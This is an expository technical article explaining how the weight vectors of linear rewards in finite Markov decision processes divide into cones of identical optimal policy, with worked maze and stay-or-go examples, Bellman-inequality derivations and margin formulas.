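# How linear reward weights divide into regions of identical optimal behavior

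## Decision problems whose reward is a weighted sum

A reward function assigns a number to each thing a decision-maker does, and the decision-maker's task is to maximize the total. Engineers often build the reward as a weighted sum of a few measurable quantities, such as travel time, fuel and collisions. Changing the weights can change which behavior is best, but when the problem has finitely many situations and actions, one behavior stays best over a range of weights until, at some threshold, another becomes best. The possible weights therefore divide into regions, and the same behavior is optimal throughout each region.

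Reading a list of weights as a description of what a system will do can be misleading. Two nearly identical lists may lead to different behavior because they lie on opposite sides of a threshold, and two very different lists may lead to the same behavior.

### The model

The usual model for such problems is the finite Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward function, transition probabilities, a probability distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after the agent takes a certain action in a certain state. The discount factor, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps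 away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

A policy specifies which action to take in each state. It may be deterministic, with one fixed action per state, or randomized, with a probability for each action. When rewards add up over time, as they do here, at least one deterministic policy is always optimal. That leaves a finite but often long list of candidates. Ten states with four actions each give 4^10, or about a million, deterministic policies.

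A feature is a measured quantity used to compute the reward. The vector φ(s,a) lists the feature values when the agent takes action a in state s, and the weight vector w has one number per feature. The reward is w·φ(s,a), the sum of the feature values, each multiplied by its weight.

Two more definitions connect the weights to behavior. The feature expectations of a policy π, written μ(π), are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent follows π. The value of π is the expected discounted total of the reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show in a couple of lines how the two are related:

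value of π = E[ Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t, a_t) | π ]

= w · E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t, a_t) | π ] = w·μ(π).

Here E[… | π] is the average over everything that might happen under π, and the sum runs over all time steps t. The first line is just the definition of value. The second moves w outside the average, which works because w is the same at every step and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. (Abbeel and Ng write their features as functions of the state alone and note that adding the action makes no difference.)

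The value of a fixed policy is linear in the weights. μ(π) accounts for all the facts about the environment (what leads where, with what probability, after what delay), and the weights only multiply it. A policy's value plotted against a single weight is therefore a straight line. The value of the *best* policy may not be, because which policy is best can change as the weight changes. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this for two objectives by drawing a line for each policy and following the upper edge of these lines, which consists of straight segments joined at corners where one policy replaces another as the best.

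Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, without changing how the policies rank. As Shi and Knox (2026) put it in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, only the direction of the weight vector matters. Authors therefore fix the scale by convention. Some make the weights sum to 1, while Shi and Knox scale the vector to length 1.

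A weighted sum is also less restrictive than it looks, because the features can be nonlinear functions of the state, as Brown and Niekum (2019) point out in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Abbeel and Ng observe that if a designer gave every state-action pair its own feature, the weights could express any reward. But people would not recognize a list of thousands of such weights as a set of preferences, and much of the appeal of weighted rewards is that people believe they can interpret them.

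### Who uses weighted rewards, and how people read them

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start from observed behavior and look for a reward that would explain it. Abbeel and Ng used highway driving as an example. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not trust themselves to write down a reward function for driving well, and that engineers they had talked to adjusted such functions by hand until the behavior looked right. In their experiment, one of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and an algorithm then searched for weights on 15 features that would produce similar driving. For the "nice" style, it found weights of −0.0767 on collisions and +0.0318 on the right lane, which the driver preferred. For the "nasty" style, in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, the weight on collisions was +0.2340.

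Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense. They add that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, only that the resulting policy does about as well as the demonstrator. This caveat matters for the fifth style, in which the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars. Collisions received a slightly positive weight, 0.0094, which taken literally would mean that the driver preferred to collide.

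People still choose a linear reward partly because they hope to interpret its weights. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear reward to fraudsters' payment histories from Ant International, a digital payment company, so that an analyst can trace each part of a score to a named behavior. One feature marks a switch to a different card on the same device just after the system has rejected a payment as risky.

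In robotics, preference learning has a person demonstrate a task or choose between possible movements, and software estimates the person's weights from those demonstrations or choices. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have a simulated arm carry a cup of coffee, with features for the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a person and how upright the cup stays. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes such weights as the user's trade-off across the features of the task. For a simulated car, *QuickLAP* (2025) lists weights of 5 for speed, 2.5 for lane, 20 for off-road, 40 for cones, 50 for other cars and 3 for puddles in its fullest scenarios. Each weight applies per unit of its feature, so the weights alone don't rank the features by importance. For example, a weight of 40 on a feature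 that never exceeds 0.1 can contribute less than a weight of 5 on a feature that reaches 1.

In multi-objective planning, the designer treats the features as separate objectives and supplies the weights later, or tries out many. The weights sometimes have an exact meaning. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company whose policies yield different amounts of several minerals. The weights are the (rescaled) prices per kilo, and w·μ(π) is the value of the haul at that day's prices. Similarly, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, express safety, energy and the driver's time in money for a truck on a highway, so equal weights amount to maximizing the trip's revenue minus its costs.

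*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls linear weights "by far the most popular" way to combine objectives in such problems. Shi and Knox list interpretability as one advantage of linear weights, as do de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026). The latter also make explicit a common assumption that raising the weight on an objective raises how much of it the agent obtains. A small example shows in what sense this is true.

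### The guinea pig maze

Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, imagine a guinea pig running through a familiar maze with four stashes of food. The experimenter returns the animal to its cage after it eats one stash, so each run yields only one. Each stash has two features, the amounts of hay and carrot. Location 1 has [1, 0], location 2 has [0, 1], location 3 has [0.6, 0.6], and location 4 has [0.7, 0.4].

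The maze is deterministic, and the only choice that matters is where to go, so there are four deterministic policies, one per location. If all the stashes are equally far away, discounting affects them equally and can be ignored. The feature expectations of the four policies are then the four food vectors.

Barrett and Narayanan let the two weights sum to 1, so a single number h, the weight on hay, describes a guinea pig's tastes. The weight on carrot is 1 − h. In their example, Chester likes only hay (h = 1), Milo likes only carrot (h = 0), and Louis likes both equally (h = 0.5). Given h, the value of each location is easy to calculate.

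| Location | Hay, carrot | Value | At h = 0.3 | At h = 0.5 | At h = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | h | 0.30 | 0.50 | **0.70** |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 − h | **0.70** | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.3h | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Location 3 is worth 0.6 to every animal, since 0.6h + 0.6(1 − h) = 0.6. Location 1 is worth h, so it is better than location 3 when h is above 0.6. Location 2 is worth 1 − h, so it is better than location 3 when h is below 0.4. An animal should therefore go to location 1 if its hay weight is above 0.6, location 2 if it is below 0.4, and location 3 if it is in between. At exactly 0.4 or 0.6, two locations tie.

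Location 4 is never the best choice. To beat location 3 it needs 0.4 + 0.3h > 0.6, which means h above 2/3. To beat location 1 it needs 0.4 + 0.3h > h, which means h below 4/7, or about 0.57. No number satisfies both. Location 4 comes closest at h = 0.6, where it is worth 0.58 and its two rivals 0.60. (Barrett and Narayanan justify the upper threshold by remarking that above it no location except the first pays more than 0.6. That is not quite right, since location 4 pays 0.61 at h = 0.7, but the threshold stands because location 1 pays more still.)

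This is true even though no other location is better than location 4 on both foods. Location 1 has more hay but no carrot, while locations 2 and 3 have more carrot but less hay. In multi-objective planning, location 4 is called Pareto optimal, which means that no alternative is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one.

A combination of two other locations rules out location 4. Suppose the guinea pig goes to location 1 with probability 0.3 and to location 3 with probability 0.7. On average it gets 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 of hay and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of carrot, which is more of both than location 4 provides. An animal that cares about at least one of the foods and dislikes neither therefore values this gamble above location 4. The gamble's value is a weighted average of the values of locations 1 and 3, so at least one of them is worth at least as much as the gamble, and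 therefore more than location 4.

The same thing can happen in other problems. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example in which a policy is Pareto optimal among deterministic policies but is not optimal for any choice of linear weights. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who prefers a site with a little of two minerals, because it keeps clients with different interests partly satisfied, even though one of the specialized sites would be the better choice at any set of prices. The owner's preference is rational, but a weighted sum cannot represent it.

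When a guinea pig's weight on hay, h, rises from 0.59 to 0.61, the best diet goes from [0.6, 0.6] to [1, 0], so the carrot disappears. The value of the best choice hardly moves, from 0.60 to 0.61. Raising h further, from 0.61 to 1, does not change the diet. The assumption that de las Heras Molins and colleagues identify therefore holds in the maze, since more weight on hay never leads to less hay. But the amount of hay rises in two jumps, from 0 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 1, and most changes in h do not affect the diet.

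The boundaries at hay weights of 0.4 and 0.6 depend on the food in the maze, not on Louis's own weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and a small change to the maze moves them. If location 3 is one step farther away than the rest and the discount factor is 0.9, its food counts as [0.54, 0.54]. Louis, whose tastes haven't changed, should now go to location 4, which is worth 0.55 to him. Location 4 was previously not the best choice for any weights, but it is now best for every hay weight from about 0.47 to 0.57. Location 3 is best only from 0.46 to about 0.47.

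You can work all of this out by hand for four options, but with a million policies and a dozen features it is much less obvious where the thresholds come from, how many there are, and how close a given weight vector is to the nearest one.

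## Why each policy is optimal on a cone of weight vectors

Take two policies, π and π′. Under weights w, π does at least as well as π′ exactly when w·μ(π) ≥ w·μ(π′), which is the same as

w·(μ(π) − μ(π′)) ≥ 0.

The vector in parentheses does not depend on the weights, so the inequality restricts w to a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat surface through the origin. The policy π is optimal when the inequality holds against every other deterministic policy, so its optimality region is the intersection of finitely many such half-spaces, called a convex polyhedral cone. "Cone" means that if w belongs to the region, so does every positive multiple of w. The region is also convex, so if π is optimal under two weight vectors, it is optimal under any weighted average of them.

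In the guinea pig maze, let the weights on hay and carrot be any two numbers h and c, which need not sum to 1. Location 3 is worth 0.6h + 0.6c. It is at least as good as location 1 when c ≥ (2/3)h, and at least as good as location 2 when h ≥ (2/3)c. Comparing it with location 4 adds no further condition. Location 3 is therefore optimal in the wedge between the rays from the origin through (h, c) = (3, 2) and (2, 3). The line h + c = 1 crosses this wedge from h = 0.4 to h = 0.6, which is why the thresholds are at those values when the weights sum to 1.

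This short argument proves that the regions are cones, but it isn't very useful for finding them. With ten states and four actions, each policy has about a million deterministic alternatives, and the argument gives one inequality for each alternative. A geometric derivation shows how the regions fit together, and an algebraic one reduces the number of inequalities to 30 per policy.

### The achievable set and its corners

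The feature expectations of each deterministic policy define a point in a space with one axis per feature. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between two policies, then follows the chosen one, obtains on average the midpoint of their two points. A biased coin gives any other point on the segment between them, depending on the bias. Randomizing among more policies in the same way can achieve every weighted average of the deterministic points.

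No policy can reach a point outside this set of averages. Luo and Pappas (2026) prove this by contradiction in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* for problems in which the agent minimizes a long-run average cost, and the same argument works for discounted rewards. If some policy did reach a point outside, a flat surface would separate that point from all the deterministic ones. The policy would then do better than every deterministic policy under a weight vector perpendicular to that surface. This is impossible because every weight vector has an optimal deterministic policy.

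The achievable set is therefore a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners (vertices), and each corner has a deterministic policy that reaches it. In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove this for the discounted case. They also note that the agent doesn't need to toss a coin at the start, because policies that randomize separately in each state reach exactly the same points.

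Not every deterministic policy is at a corner. In the maze, the achievable set is a triangle with corners at locations 1, 2 and 3, and location 4 lies inside it. From any point inside the triangle, a small enough step in the direction of w stays in the triangle and raises the value. Location 4 is therefore not optimal for any nonzero weights, even those of an animal that dislikes one or both foods.

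To find the best achievable point for a given w, slide a line (in three dimensions, a plane) perpendicular to w across the set in the direction of w. The last point it touches is the best one. Usually this is a single corner, but if the line is parallel to an edge, it touches the whole edge last, and all the policies on that edge tie. The normal cone of a corner v contains the weight vectors for which v is among the last points touched:

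N(v) = { w : w·v ≥ w·x for every achievable x }.

The normal cone at v is exactly the set of weights for which any policy with feature expectations v is optimal. For any weights, the sliding line touches at least one corner last, so the normal cones together cover all of weight space, and they overlap only at weights where policies tie.

Yang (2026) adds in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* that each corner is the only best outcome for some weights, while any other outcome can at most tie for best. In Yang's example, a dispatcher at a freight terminal scores routes on two criteria, and the achievable totals are (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 2). The first four are the corners of a square, and each is the only best outcome for one particular combination of positive and negative signs on the two weights. The point (1, 2) is the middle of the upper edge, and it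 ties for best when the first weight is zero and the second is positive. If the first weight is not zero, one of the upper corners is better.

The shape of the set also determines how wide the regions are. With two features, the angle of a corner and the angle of its normal cone add up to 180 degrees. Location 3 is at a blunt corner of the triangle, about 157 degrees, so its region spans only 23 degrees. A policy that is barely better than a mixture of its neighbors therefore has a narrow region. Locations 1 and 2 are at sharp corners of about 11 degrees, so their regions span 169 degrees each, mostly at negative weights, which describe an animal that would rather avoid one or both foods.

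### The Bellman inequalities

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterizes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The result uses Richard Bellman's dynamic programming principle that a policy is optimal from every state if and only if the agent can never gain by deviating from it for a single step.

To apply this to weighted features, let μ^π(s,b) be the expected discounted feature totals when the agent starts in state s, takes action b once, and follows π from then on. The value of doing so is w·μ^π(s,b). Policy π is then optimal exactly when

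w·( μ^π(s,π(s)) − μ^π(s,b) ) ≥ 0 for every state s and every action b.

Brown and Niekum restate the theorem in this form. Each inequality is still linear in w and defines a half-space through the origin, so the region is still a cone. But the number of inequalities now depends on the number of states and actions, not the number of policies. For example, ten states with three alternative actions each give 30 inequalities.

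If no single deviation from π improves on it, then no rival policy does either, even one that differs from π in many states. Suppose the agent follows a rival policy for n steps and then returns to π. The last of those n actions is a single deviation followed by π, so replacing it with π's action does not lower the return. The action before it is then also a single deviation followed by π, so it can be replaced too, and so on back to the first action. Following the rival for n steps and then returning to π is therefore never better than following π throughout. As n grows, discounting makes the rewards after step n negligible, so following the rival forever is no better either.

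Many of the 30 inequalities are usually redundant. Brown and Niekum draw the region for a grid of six cells, one of which is the goal, with one feature for white cells and another for grey. The policy they show goes around the grey cell, which is optimal when both weights are negative and the grey weight is negative enough to make the detour worthwhile. The five non-goal cells have three alternative actions each, which gives 15 inequalities. The region is a wedge in the plane and has only two sides, so at most two of the 15 are needed to define it.

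The same inequalities appear in operations research. Let f(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. These numbers are never negative, and they satisfy one balance equation per state:

Σ_a f(s′,a) = (chance of starting in s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} f(s,a)·(chance that a in s leads to s′).

In words, the discounted visits to a state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. The values of f that satisfy these conditions form a polytope in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) calls it the state-action polytope. The total reward is linear in f, so finding the best policy is a linear program, a problem of maximizing a linear function under linear constraints. The feature expectations are Σ f(s,a)·φ(s,a), so the achievable set is a projection of this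 larger polytope into the few dimensions of the features.

The weights appear only in the function being maximized, not in the constraints, so changing them doesn't change the polytope. Sensitivity analysis is the standard procedure for finding how far the coefficients of a linear program can change before its solution does. The solution stays optimal as long as bringing an unused variable into use wouldn't improve it. Here the unused variables are the actions that the policy doesn't take, and the conditions for them are Ng and Russell's inequalities. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, derive the inequalities for a reward with a separate entry for each state and action, and point out that they are essentially this kind of sensitivity analysis.

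They also warn that the ranges printed by linear programming software do not describe the true region, because the software varies one entry at a time. In the maze, Louis goes to location 3 and has weights of 0.5 on both foods. With carrot fixed at 0.5, location 3 remains optimal for any hay weight from 0.33 to 0.75. The range for carrot is the same when hay is fixed at 0.5. The weights (0.7, 0.4) are within both ranges, but they make location 1 worth 0.70 and location 3 only 0.66.

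### Stay or go

A problem with two states shows how the environment affects the inequalities. An agent starts in a room where it can stay or go. If it stays, it earns one unit of feature a and faces the same choice at the next step. If it goes, it moves to a second room, earning nothing at that step and one unit of feature b at every later step.

The policy "stay" earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) units of a and no b. The policy "go" earns no a and γ/(1 − γ) units of b, since everything starts one step later. Staying is therefore optimal when w_a/(1 − γ) ≥ γ·w_b/(1 − γ), which simplifies to

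w_a ≥ γ·w_b.

The single-deviation test gives the same threshold. Suppose the agent's policy is to go, but it stays for one step first. It gains w_a now, but the one-step delay multiplies the value of going, γ·w_b/(1 − γ), by γ, which reduces that value by γ·w_b. Staying for one step is therefore better when w_a exceeds γ·w_b.

With weights (0.8, 1), the agent's optimal choice depends on γ, even though b has the larger weight. At γ = 0.9, staying is worth 8 and going is worth 9, so the agent goes, but at γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.6 and going is worth 1, so it stays. The choice changes because the boundary moves from w_a = 0.9·w_b to w_a = 0.5·w_b.

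The threshold also depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose the door sticks, so that an attempt to leave succeeds with probability p and otherwise wastes a step. Staying is then optimal when w_a ≥ γp·w_b/(1 − γ(1 − p)). With γ = 0.9 and a door that always opens, the threshold is 0.9·w_b, so an agent with weights (0.8, 1) should leave. If the door opens only 40% of the time, the threshold falls to about 0.78·w_b and the same agent should stay, so its behavior can't be predicted from the weights without knowing how often the door opens.

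### Value bends where behavior jumps

The value of the best policy, as a function of the weights, is

V*(w) = max over corners v of w·v.

Yang identifies this as the support function of the achievable set, a standard object in convex geometry. V* is the maximum of finitely many functions w·v, each linear in w, so it is continuous, piecewise linear and convex (its graph can bend upward but never downward). Within a region, V* equals w·μ(π), where π is the policy that is optimal there, so its slope with respect to each weight is the corresponding entry of μ(π). If the weight on a feature rises slightly and the policy doesn't change, the value rises by the increase times the amount of that feature the agent was already obtaining.

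In the maze with h + c = 1, the slope of the best value as h rises is −1 where location 2 is best, 0 where location 3 is best and +1 where location 1 is best. Each slope is the amount of hay minus the amount of carrot in the best diet, because raising h lowers c by the same amount. At the two thresholds, the best diet changes abruptly, but the best value is continuous and only its slope jumps.

The loss from picking the wrong policy is zero at a boundary and grows in proportion to the weights' distance from it, so an agent that makes this mistake very close to the boundary loses very little by its own weights. The mistake is minor if the weights are right, but it may matter to a person who cares about something they omit, because the two policies may differ greatly in that respect while being almost equal in value.

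The assumption that raising a weight never yields less of its feature also follows from a few lines of algebra. Let μ be optimal under w, and μ′ under w′. Then w·μ ≥ w·μ′ and w′·μ′ ≥ w′·μ. Adding the two and rearranging gives

(w′ − w)·(μ′ − μ) ≥ 0.

If w′ differs from w only in a higher weight on one feature, the agent obtains at least as much of that feature as before. This holds for any number of features and any finite environment. The quantities of the other features may go up or down, including those with large weights. If a designer raises one weight while also shifting weight among the others, the agent can obtain less of the feature whose weight went up.

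Changing the weights may also leave the optimal policy unchanged. Luo and Pappas study a sensor that sends readings over an unreliable channel and weighs the receiver's average error against the number of transmissions. Under the optimal policies, the sensor transmits once a certain number of steps have passed since its last successful update. In an example based on a two-link pendulum, where 30% of transmissions arrive, the same policy is optimal for every penalty per transmission between 108.7 and 178.1, a range in which the penalty rises by more than 60%.

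### Ties, constant features and fixed costs

On a boundary, at least two policies are optimal. Li and colleagues show that the optimal policies there are exactly the tied deterministic policies and their mixtures. In the maze, any gamble between locations 1 and 3 is optimal when the hay weight is exactly 0.6, but only then, so the gamble's region is a single ray. Brown and Niekum describe the same effect when two actions are both required to be optimal in the same state. Each action must be at least as good as the other, so the two inequalities become an equation, which removes a dimension from the region and leaves it with zero volume.

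Ties can also make unintended policies optimal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment with two states and two actions, where a designer wants the agent to use each action in exactly one state. Two policies satisfy this. No reward can make only those two optimal, because if both are optimal, both actions are optimal in each state, and so the two policies that take the same action in both states are optimal too.

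The zero vector satisfies every inequality, so it belongs to every region. *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction to inverse reinforcement learning, calls it a silly solution that is always available. Researchers recovering a reward from behavior therefore need a further criterion to choose among the weights in a region. Ng and Russell turned the choice into an optimization problem, and Komanduru and Honorio's *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a support vector machine, a method for separating sets of points.

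Nonzero weights can be just as uninformative. Suppose one feature equals 1 at every step. Its discounted total is 1/(1 − γ) under every policy, so its weight adds the same amount to every policy's value and doesn't affect the ranking. The achievable set is flat in that direction, and each region extends along it without limit, through both positive and negative weights. If a designer gave this feature a weight of 1,000, it would look like the most important feature in the list but have no effect on which policies are optimal. The same is true of any combination of features whose total is the same under every policy. For example, if the agent is either on the road or off it at every step, adding the same number to the on-road and off-road weights doesn't change the ranking.

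Brown and Niekum state that weights from a policy's region lead to no loss, except when rewards are constant. Weights on a region's boundary need the same exception. For example, a hay weight of exactly 0.6 belongs to the region of location 3, but it makes locations 1 and 3 tie. Brown and Niekum's convention is that an agent chooses evenly among tied actions, so a learner with that weight goes to location 1 half the time. Louis, who values location 3 at 0.60, would value this behavior at 0.55.

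Positive rescaling leaves the regions alone only if the weights multiply the whole reward. Designers sometimes fix one part of it, such as a known cost in dollars, and adjust the rest. A policy's value is then w·μ(π) + k(π), where k(π) is the fixed part, and π is at least as good as π′ when

w·(μ(π) − μ(π′)) ≥ k(π′) − k(π).

The boundaries are still flat, but they no longer have to pass through the origin. The regions are convex polyhedra and not necessarily cones. Add a one-time cost of 0.5 for leaving the first room, with γ = 0.9. Under weights (0.8, 1), going is worth 8.5 and staying is worth 8, so the agent goes. Divide both weights by ten, and going is worth 0.4 and staying 0.8, so the agent stays. The ratio of the weights is the same, but both have shrunk relative to the fixed cost. (A designer can recover the cones by treating the fixed part as one more feature with a weight of 1.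 The polyhedra are slices through those higher-dimensional cones.)

Slack in the inequalities has a similar effect. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) considers an agent that has watched an expert and assumes only that the expert comes within ε of the best possible value. The weights consistent with this assumption form a convex set but not a cone. If w is small enough, the values of any two policies differ by at most ε, so any expert would qualify. The paper also mentions an alternative assumption, that the expert achieves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best value when that value is positive. Rescaling the weights doesn't affect whether this assumption holds, because it multiplies both values by the same factor.

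### Optimal from the start or from every state

The two derivations give slightly different regions. The achievable set depends only on what happens from the starting states, while the Bellman inequalities must hold at every state, including those the agent never visits.

Suppose the second room also has a useless action, "idle", which earns nothing. With γ = 0.9 and weights (1, 1), the policy that stays in the first room and idles in the second is optimal from the start, because the agent never has to idle. But it violates the Bellman inequality for the second room, where collecting b is better. The policy's region includes every pair of positive weights with w_a ≥ 0.9·w_b if the policy must be optimal only from the start, but contains only weights with w_b ≤ 0 if it must be optimal from every state.

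Abel and colleagues give a similar example, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent cannot reach, so no reward can make one better than the other from the start. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent has some chance of starting in each state. A policy that is optimal on average over the starting states is then optimal from all of them, because a shortfall in any state would lower the average. Without this assumption, the region of weights where a policy is optimal from the start is at least as large as the one the Bellman inequalities give, and may be much larger.

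A policy must also pass the single-deviation test in every state. With weights (0.5, 1), the policy of staying in the first room and idling in the second looks optimal if we measure the effect of each one-action change only from the first room. Moving to the second room and idling there earns 0, and collecting b there instead of idling changes nothing if the agent never leaves the first room. But making both changes earns 9, while staying earns 5.

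### Neighboring policies differ in one action

When the weight vector crosses a boundary between regions, the optimum moves from one corner of the achievable set to a neighboring corner, connected to the first by an edge. Li and colleagues prove that, almost surely, the deterministic policies at the two ends of an edge choose different actions in only one state. A search can therefore move from an optimal policy to each of its neighbors by changing the action in one state.

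To see why, consider weights under which the whole edge is optimal and nothing else is. Both policies are then optimal from every state. If they differ in two states, their actions must tie in both, so the two hybrid policies, which take one action from each policy, are also optimal. The feature expectations of all four policies must then lie on the edge. Four points generally do not lie on one line, and a slight change to a transition probability or a reward would break the alignment. If the policies differ in only one state, there are no hybrids, so no such alignment is needed.

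"Almost surely" here means that if someone drew the transition probabilities and feature values at random from a continuous range, the chance of an exception would be zero. But designers don't draw environments at random. A typical grid world has moves that always succeed, features that are either 0 or 1, and many identical cells, and this kind of regularity produces exact alignments.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to start in either of two identical copies of the stay-or-go problem. With γ = 0.9 and w_b = 1, both copies have their threshold at w_a = 0.9. When w_a falls below 0.9, the agent switches from staying to leaving in both copies at once. Now let staying in the right-hand copy earn 1.01 units of a per step. The threshold there drops to about 0.891, and between 0.891 and 0.9 the agent leaves the left-hand copy but stays in the right-hand one. Crossing each boundary now changes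 only one action, as the theorem says. But the boundaries are so close that a designer who adjusted w_a in steps of 0.05 would still see both actions change together.

Luo and Pappas prove a version without the "almost surely" qualification, but for the larger state-action polytope. With ten states and four actions, each corner of that polytope lies where 40 independent constraints hold with equality. Ten of these are equations that every policy satisfies, and the other 30 hold because the agent never takes the three unused actions in each state. Two corners are neighbors when they share 39 of the 40 constraints. Each state in which the policies differ removes one shared constraint, so neighbors differ in exactly one state. Luo and Pappas also state the result for the set of objective totals, but there it needs the qualification of Li and colleagues, because projecting the polytope onto a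 few features can make corners neighbors that were not neighbors before, as in the two identical rooms.

The effect of changing one action in one state depends on how often the agent uses the action and where it leads. In the sensor problem, neighboring policies differ by only one step in how long the sensor waits before it transmits. In the stay-or-go problem, changing one action replaces all of the agent's earnings, from 10 units of a to 9 units of b. The difference in feature expectations between two such policies equals the discounted number of visits to the state under the new policy, multiplied by the effect of taking the new action once and then following the old policy. When an agent switches from going to staying, one use of "stay" gains 1 unit of a and loses 0.9 units of b. The agent makes 10 discounted visits to the first room under the new policy, so the total change is +10 units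 of a and −9 units of b. At a fork in a road, the agent may use the new action only once, but every state it visits afterwards can be different, even though its actions in those states have not changed.

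## How far a weight vector is from the next change of behavior

Suppose π is the only optimal policy under w, and someone changes the weights by adding a small vector e. Write d for μ(π) − μ(π′), the difference in feature expectations between π and a rival π′. The lead of π over the rival is w·d, and the change alters it by e·d. Among all changes of a given length, the most damaging one points directly opposite to d and reduces the lead by its own length times the length of d. The shortest change that produces a tie therefore has length w·d/|d|, and the margin is the smallest such length over all rivals:

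margin(w) = min over π′ of w·(μ(π) − μ(π′)) / |μ(π) − μ(π′)|.

The minimum leaves out rivals with the same feature expectations as π, because no change in the weights can separate them from π. It can also leave out randomized rivals, because a randomized policy is never closer than the closest policy it mixes. The lead of π over the randomized policy is the average of its leads over the mixed policies, and the length of the difference in feature expectations is at most the average of the corresponding lengths.

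Nguyen, Gust and Le (2026), in *PolyStepOR*, prove the same formula for minimizing a linear cost over any finite set of decisions. They explain the ratio as the gap between two decisions divided by the fastest rate at which a change can close it. Because the rate matters too, the second-best policy at the current weights is not necessarily the next to become optimal when the weights change. For Louis, who weights hay and carrot equally, location 3 is worth 0.60, location 4 is worth 0.55 and location 1 is worth 0.50. As the hay weight h rises, location 4 gains on location 3 by 0.3 per unit and would not catch up until h = 0.67, while location 1 gains by 1 per unit and catches up at h = 0.6.

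Everything in the formula except w depends on the environment, which determines which policies exist and how much of each feature they produce. An engineer therefore can't calculate the margin from the weights alone, even if they are exact.

### The same weights in three mazes

In the original maze, a guinea pig with a hay weight of 0.62 and a carrot weight of 0.38 goes to location 1, which is worth 0.62. Suppose the experimenter then removes location 3, and then location 4.

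| Locations in the maze | Nearest rival | Tie at h = | Distance in h | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.028 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.068 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.170 |

The last column gives the margin from the formula, which allows the two weights to change independently. The column before it gives the distance when the weights must sum to 1, so only h can change. Nguyen and colleagues' version of the formula handles such restrictions by counting only the permitted changes in the denominator. For locations 1 and 3, the lead is 0.02 and shrinks by 1 per unit of h, so the distance is 0.02.

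The animal has the same weights and goes to the same location in all three mazes, so an observer could not tell from its weights or behavior that it is six times as far from a change in the third maze as in the first. The behavior it would change to also differs between mazes. In the second maze, location 4 is the best choice for hay weights between about 0.46 and 0.57, although it was never the best choice in the original maze.

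If a designer uses one list of weights in several environments, a change to the weights is guaranteed to preserve behavior in all of them only if it is shorter than the smallest margin. Of these three mazes, the first has the smallest margin.

Margins are comparable only when the weights have the same scale, because doubling all the weights doubles the margin without changing behavior. The distance also depends on the units of the features. An angle does not depend on the scale of the weights. *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (2026) uses a lower limit on the angle between a predicted cost vector and the vectors at which decisions tie. In the original maze, the weights (0.62, 0.38) are about 2.2 degrees from the nearest tie.

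### Computing the margin in larger problems

Computing the margin doesn't require a comparison with every rival, because the Bellman inequalities describe the region with far fewer flat surfaces. The distance from a point inside the region to its boundary is the distance to the nearest of these surfaces. The margin is therefore the smallest value of

w·( μ^π(s,π(s)) − μ^π(s,b) ) / | μ^π(s,π(s)) − μ^π(s,b) |

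over all states s and alternative actions b. For ten states and four actions, this takes 30 divisions instead of about a million. The time it takes to build the inequalities for one policy, as Oh and Kim point out, does not depend on how many other policies are optimal somewhere.

This shortcut is exact if the policy must be optimal from every state, but it can understate the margin if only the starting state matters. Suppose the stay-or-go problem has γ = 0.9, weights (1, 0.1), and a second room where the agent can either collect b or idle. The nearest Bellman inequality is the one for the second room, where collecting b stops being better than idling if b's weight falls by 0.1. But the agent stays in the first room, so that change would not affect its behavior. The weights would have to move by about 0.68 for the agent to leave the first room.

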